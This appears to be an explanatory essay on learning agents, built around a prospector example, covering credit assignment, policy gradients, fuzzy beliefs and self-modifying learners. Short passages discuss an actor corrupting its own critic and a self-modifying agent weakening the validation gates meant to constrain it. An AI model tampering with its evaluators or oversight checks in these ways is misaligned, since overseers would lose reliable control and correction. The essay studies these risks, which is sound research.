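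A simpler version of the agent does use its self-model in planning. Like Self-AIXI, it optimizes only the next action and assumes it will then behave as predicted, but it can also learn about the environment from its actions. Under additional assumptions, its behavior converges to that of an agent that plans indefinitely far ahead.

For the best response to be well defined, the agent must give every possible history a positive probability, which the paper calls a grain of uncertainty. This avoids dividing by zero, but it doesn't ensure that the agent values unusual acts correctly. Suppose the prospector is 99 percent sure he is in a universe where half of all wells strike oil and he drills at only one site in a thousand. He gives the other 1 percent to a universe where he drills at half of all sites and none have oil. Because drilling is much more likely in the second universe, conditioning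 on it raises that universe's probability to about 83 percent. He therefore values drilling at about −4.7 and leaves, even though he is almost certain he is in a universe where drilling is worth 2.

In this case, updating on his own actions eventually helps. Each time he leaves, the second universe loses about half its weight, because it predicted that he would drill half the time. After he has left four sites, drilling looks slightly better than leaving, so he tries it. But if a universe without oil predicted his leaving as well as the other one did, leaving would never lower its weight. If that weight started high enough, he could go on leaving forever without drilling, and his self-model would correctly predict that he would leave every time.

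## Can beliefs be learned from reward instead of accuracy?

A prospector who wrongly thinks drilling is hopeless may never drill, so he can predict everything he sees and never find oil. He might do better to judge his beliefs by the money they bring in. He needs beliefs to calculate expected utility, so using it to judge those same beliefs is circular. But the utility he has already received is a number in his accounts, and he would avoid the circularity if he could learn from that number alone.

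### Which belief earned the reward?

Suppose the prospector drills in March because he believes the rock holds oil and the price will stay high. He strikes oil, the price falls, and he ends the year with a loss. He can't tell from his accounts which belief to revise. Perhaps he should revise neither, because the bet was good and he was unlucky.

In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Demski describes the general task of using feedback on an agent's performance to improve a strategy made of interacting parts. He argues that this requires a model of what caused the feedback. When a company loses money, its managers can usually tell whether weak sales or high production costs are responsible, and they know roughly which employees affect each. They may also decide that a recession caused the loss and fire nobody. But such a model is itself a set of beliefs. If the prospector wanted to learn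 it from reward too, he would need another model to work out which parts of the first one had earned the reward.

Learning to predict is easier than learning from reward. Once a prospector has drilled a well, he knows whether a higher or lower credence in oil would have been more accurate. But he can't tell from a reward of 2 whether to drill more often, because he doesn't see what he would have earned elsewhere. Demski calls this difference the gradient gap, where a gradient is a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement.

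John Holland made an early attempt to do without a good model in the 1970s, when he began designing programs made of many small rules. A rule that produced a good output received credit and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. But useless rules could then accumulate credit by activating useful ones. Kenneth de Jong and Stephen Smith instead evolved whole sets of rules that succeeded or failed together, but they gave up Holland's aim of learning while the program was running.

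The prospector could try whole belief schemes in the same way, using scheme A for ten years and scheme B for the next ten. The comparison is fair only if the two decades are alike and the second doesn't begin with debts from the first. Tobias Glasmachers and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a learner that tries every computable policy for longer and longer periods, while spending a growing share of its time on the best one so far. The learner needs an ergodic environment, one that keeps returning to the same states, so that the effects of earlier policies eventually fade.

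Schmidhuber also designed a learner that decides for itself when to evaluate its recent changes. If its average reward since a change is below its lifetime average, it undoes the change. Demski compares this to getting amnesia after every rough period. The method doesn't need ergodicity, but it fails if rewards steadily decline for a reason unrelated to the changes. If the prospector's license fee went up every year, he would keep undoing good changes because a worse year followed each one. AIXI could learn about the fee and allow for it.

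One reader of the essay suggested crediting each part of a strategy by rerunning the decision without that part and measuring how much worse the result is. Demski replied that an agent living through a single history needs a model to rerun anything.

### Learning from reward without a model

Another reader thought policy-gradient learning was a counterexample. Such a learner chooses its acts at random and adjusts their probabilities according to the rewards that follow. It can do this without identifying which act caused which reward.

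Suppose the prospector drills with probability q, and half of all sites have oil. Drilling is then worth 2 on average, so his expected reward is 2q, and it rises by 2 for each unit increase in q. He doesn't know this. After each site, he divides his reward by q if he drilled, or by −(1 − q) if he left. With q = 0.5, the result is 20 after a strike, −12 after a dry hole and 0 after leaving. These have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so their average is

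0.25 × 20 − 0.25 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

This is the correct slope. If he moves q a little in the direction of each result, he will drill more often in the long run, without ever having a credence in oil.

Unrelated rewards don't change the average. Suppose he also gets 100 in rent at every site, whatever he does. The three results become 220, 188 and −200, but their average is still 2. Each result now gives him very little information about drilling, so he needs far more sites to see the pattern.

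Demski first answered that the standard method, REINFORCE, works only if experience comes in separate episodes, such as games of chess. The reader suggested giving an act less credit the longer ago it happened. Demski called this a fixed and rather poor model of which acts cause which rewards, but then changed his mind. The learner will sometimes penalize an act for a loss it didn't cause, but it will also sometimes reward an act for a gain it didn't cause, and these errors should average out. The declining weights can represent how much the agent cares about distant rewards, instead of a belief about causes. He conceded that the method was "a plausible counterexample", but thought it might still depend on ergodicity.

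In the revised essay, he is still unsure which assumptions are essential, but policy gradients do seem to him to need ergodicity, because the errors cancel only if the agent faces the same situation repeatedly. He adds that even if real life eventually repeats itself, the errors could take until the heat death of the universe to cancel. He therefore no longer claims that every learner needs a rich model, but he still claims that it needs some assumption connecting acts with rewards.

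The prospector learns from reward how often to drill, but not how likely oil is. If he used the same method to adjust a credence, credences of 0.5 and 0.9 would earn the same reward whenever both made him drill. If he dealt with the bank that lends only to confident people, the inflated credence would earn him more, 2 instead of 0, but it would be a poor guide when someone offered him the overpriced ticket.

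### One agent with two aims

Many practical learners combine reward with prediction. In actor-critic learning, one part of the program, the critic, learns to predict total future reward. The other part, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat an act if the critic's estimate rises after it. Researchers call the method "model-free" because it doesn't predict what the agent will observe, but Demski points out that the critic still learns to predict something.

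If the actor could adjust the critic, it could make the critic predict a high reward after every act, and the estimates would then be useless for learning. The prospector would again be certain of oil, as he was when he scored each scheme by its own beliefs. Demski therefore suspects that an agent needs a system that learns only from accuracy and that the rest of the agent can't corrupt.

He finds this unsatisfactory, partly because practical concerns should have some influence on beliefs. An agent with limited computing power has to decide which predictions are worth its time, but letting practical concerns influence that choice might also let the agent distort its predictions. He also doubts that such an agent would tile. It tries to maximize utility when reasoning about the world and accuracy when reasoning about its beliefs, so he describes it as "two different consequentialist agents".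 If it could rewrite itself, it might remove the separation that allowed it to learn.

One reply was that an ordinary predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to improve accuracy, so it doesn't have an aim in this sense. It doesn't search through possible beliefs for the ones that would make it most accurate, the way an agent searches through possible actions. Demski agreed completely and admitted that he had overdramatized. In his restatement of the problem, an agent sits on top of machinery that isn't an agent, and the agent must not be able to manipulate this machinery freely.

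Another reader compared his beliefs to a pocket calculator. He wants them to be accurate because accurate beliefs help him achieve his goals, and the calculator doesn't need to share those goals. Demski largely agreed. Both thought the predictor should be open to some practical influence but hard to corrupt. Demski added that a predictor with access to the rest of the agent's plans can take attempts to fool it into account. He thinks people may manage with a messy compromise, in which wishes bias beliefs but nobody can fully choose what to believe.

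The calculator is a good answer to the worry about two agents. An agent that sees how corrupting its predictor would affect its later choices has a reason not to corrupt it, just as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent had a reason to avoid harmful changes to its policy. But it has to predict those effects with its current predictor. Demski similarly concludes that in machine learning generally, we need beliefs to get started and can't justify the results without relying on beliefs again.

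### Fuzzy beliefs

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the theory of learning agents, replied that some learners don't separate beliefs from utility at all. She gave the example of an agent with fuzzy beliefs, which assign each possible environment μ a number φ(μ) between 0 and 1 for how fully the agent counts it as possible. These numbers aren't probabilities and needn't sum to 1. With utilities between 0 and 1, the value of a policy π is

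V_π = min_μ (E_μ^π[U] + 1 − φ(μ))

where E_μ^π[U] is the expected utility of following π in μ. The agent judges each policy by its worst environment, but adds 1 − φ(μ) to the expected utility in μ, so an implausible environment has to be much worse than a plausible one to affect the result. Suppose the prospector counts every probability of oil from 0.3 to 0.9 as fully possible, and the others are too implausible to matter. The worst case for drilling is 0.3, so he leaves.

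After observing a history h, the agent updates how plausible it finds each environment ν as a description of what comes next. It builds a composite environment that behaves like ν after h and like a worst environment μ* everywhere else. The new plausibility of ν is the old plausibility of this composite, plus a constant. The agent finds μ* by comparing the best utility it could get in each environment, with the same allowance for implausibility. So its utilities and available policies affect how it updates.

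For example, a bet can affect the prospector's beliefs even after a test result cancels it. Suppose the test is equally likely to be positive or negative, and he has a large bet on oil that counts only if the result is negative. He thinks the chance of oil is probably similar after either result, and he considers an environment less plausible the more the two chances differ. The worst environment for him then has no oil after a negative result, so after a positive result, environments with little oil are the most plausible. If he had instead bet against oil, and the bet were large enough to outweigh his interest in drilling, environments with plenty of oil would be the most plausible after a positive result.

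Kosoy regards agents of this kind as a rigorous version of updateless choice, even though they seem to engage in wishful thinking or its opposite. In updateless choice, a decision after one result can also depend on what was at stake after another. Her rule therefore answers Demski's complaint that accuracy and utility need separate systems. It doesn't give the agent a neutral starting point, because someone has to choose φ. Someone also has to choose the probability measure that her test for whether an agent can learn uses to average the agent's shortfall over fuzzy hypotheses.

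### Hypotheses about how to judge hypotheses

Demski has also considered letting an agent learn how to evaluate its hypotheses. Each hypothesis would include a description of the world and how much weight each hypothesis should get. The agent could then get feedback on its way of thinking as well as on its predictions. But its confidence in a hypothesis may then depend on its confidence in that same hypothesis.

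Suppose the prospector has two hypotheses about the rock. According to the first, the first deserves a weight of 0.8, and according to the second, the first deserves 0.4. If x is the weight he gives the first, and he averages their advice using that weight, then

x = 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x)

so x is 2/3. Now he drills a well, and the result is twice as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. Conditionalizing raises x to 0.80. But each hypothesis can also conditionalize its advice, which raises the two recommended weights to about 0.89 and 0.57. If he solves the equation again with these numbers, x is about 0.84.

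The prospector has two answers, although he used Bayes's rule at every step. Demski points out that an observation changes the hypotheses' weights directly, and then changes them again because hypotheses that recommend or reject each other have gained or lost influence. He thinks it is unclear how these changes should work together. He doesn't expect this problem alone to take years to solve, but a solution may be hard to combine with the other things he wants from a learner. The agent would also need a starting rule for averaging the hypotheses' advice, and it couldn't take that rule from them without already having a way to weigh them.

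### When useful changes destroy the ability to learn

An agent could keep learning by accuracy and use utility only to decide how to change the way it learns. Wang, Dorchen and Jin show how this can go wrong in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), previously titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*. The agent they study makes a change whenever it can prove that, given its evidence, the change immediately increases its utility. It can change its updating rule, the hypotheses it considers, the structure of its program, the machine it runs on, or the rule by which it approves changes. Its utility may depend on speed or fit to past data, so higher utility needn't mean greater accuracy on new cases.

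In one of their examples, a program sorts points into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point, and it may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases utility. The prospector could use such a program to predict oil from a single seismic reading. If he has drilled ten wells with different readings, some polynomial of degree 9 will fit the results whatever they were, so a perfect fit gives him no information about the eleventh well.

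The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of cases for which a family of hypotheses can fit every possible combination of results. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. Write G for all the hypotheses the agent could ever reach through its own changes. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent keeps a standard guarantee of learning if and only if

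VC(G) ≤ K

for some finite K. The guarantee is that a number of examples fixed in advance will probably be enough for the agent to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in G, whatever process produces the examples.

The earlier version put the limit on each family of hypotheses the agent might adopt, and separately assumed that they all belonged to one limited family. The later version puts the limit directly on the set of all hypotheses the agent can reach. Limiting each family alone would not be enough, because a family with only one hypothesis has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can move between all such families can reach any hypothesis.

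They also prove that an agent can lose the guarantee by following its utility. If its utility includes a bonus for flexibility, and it can always find a change that increases flexibility without worsening its fit to the data, it will accept such changes forever. The proof depends largely on the bonus. An agent that valued only fit would have no reason to continue once it fit every case perfectly, though the prospector's program might reach degree 9 before it stopped. Wang and colleagues note that any agent allowed to increase its flexibility may cross the limit, with or without a bonus.

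Their remedy is to accept a change only if it passes two gates:

- On a separate set of validation cases, the new predictor's error rate must be lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ.
- The new hypotheses must belong to a family fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most a limit K(m) that depends on the number m of training examples.

Here ε is the largest error to expect in any measured error rate, and τ is the minimum improvement the agent requires. Suppose ε is 0.05, τ is 0.02 and the old predictor misjudges 30 percent of the validation wells. The new one must misjudge no more than 18 percent. Its true error rate is then at most 23 percent, while the old one's is at least 25 percent, so the change lowers the true error rate by at least 2 percentage points. If the program starts with a true error rate of 30 percent and the best predictor in the permitted family has one of 10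 percent, it can accept at most ten changes.

In the earlier version's experiments, the agent guided by utility alone had a test loss (the average penalty on new cases) of 0.409. With the two gates, the loss was 0.350, so removing them raised it by about 17 percent. The agent did noticeably worse without the gates, but it was far from failing to learn completely.

The theorem is about a worst-case guarantee, and an agent can learn a great deal without one. An agent using the universal prior soon learns any pattern that a short program can describe, even though the prior covers every computable pattern and so has no finite VC dimension. The proofs also assume that the examples are independent draws from a fixed source. A prospector who drills only where his program predicts oil doesn't get such examples, so the gates can't guarantee that the sites he avoids are dry.

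The first gate tests accuracy on cases the learner hasn't trained on, so it reintroduces Demski's protected system. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can change the gates may have a reason to weaken them, and they don't claim to have solved this problem. Someone has to keep the gates fixed or enforce them from outside, or the agent has to apply the same limit to any change in the gates themselves. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a system that has made itself too flexible may no longer apply its trainers' corrections correctly to new cases, because those corrections are also a limited set of examples.

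### What trainers and natural selection can judge

Natural selection seems to do what the prospector hoped to. As Demski notes, it improves behavior directly through reproductive success, without a model of why some animals leave more descendants. But an animal can't learn this way during its own life, because the feedback requires it to die. Someone who breeds animals or programs can copy the procedure, but has to decide which to keep.

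*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes evolution and markets as learning on two levels. An outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, is slow and wasteful but depends on real outcomes. It trains and limits an inner process that learns quickly but may be misguided.

If half of all sites have oil, the three conditionalizers who start with credences of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.9 in oil earn an average of 0, 3.4 and 2 per site, respectively, using the free test. Suppose many companies use each scheme, and every company pays 2.5 per site in running costs. In the long run, only the companies that start at 0.3 survive. A company that starts at 0.01 never drills and ranks its own scheme first until it goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy removes it without anyone having to work out the probability of oil.

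An outside trainer can make a better comparison by starting copies of a learner from the same point with different belief schemes and seeing how each does. The trainer can include schemes that the learner would never try because it expects them to be disastrous, and can erase a copy's mistakes afterward. An agent with one life can't observe what it would have earned under another scheme. It could study other agents, as the patient's doctor did, but it would have to use its own beliefs to judge whether their results apply to it.

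Which schemes selection and training favor depends on the standard applied and the conditions at the time. If running costs were only 1 per site, the companies that start at 0.9 would survive too, although they earn less. If the bank lent only to confident prospectors, selection would favor overconfidence. And if oil became rare in the region, a long record of survival would no longer show that a scheme was good. A surviving company can use its record as evidence for its scheme only if it has reason to believe that conditions haven't changed.
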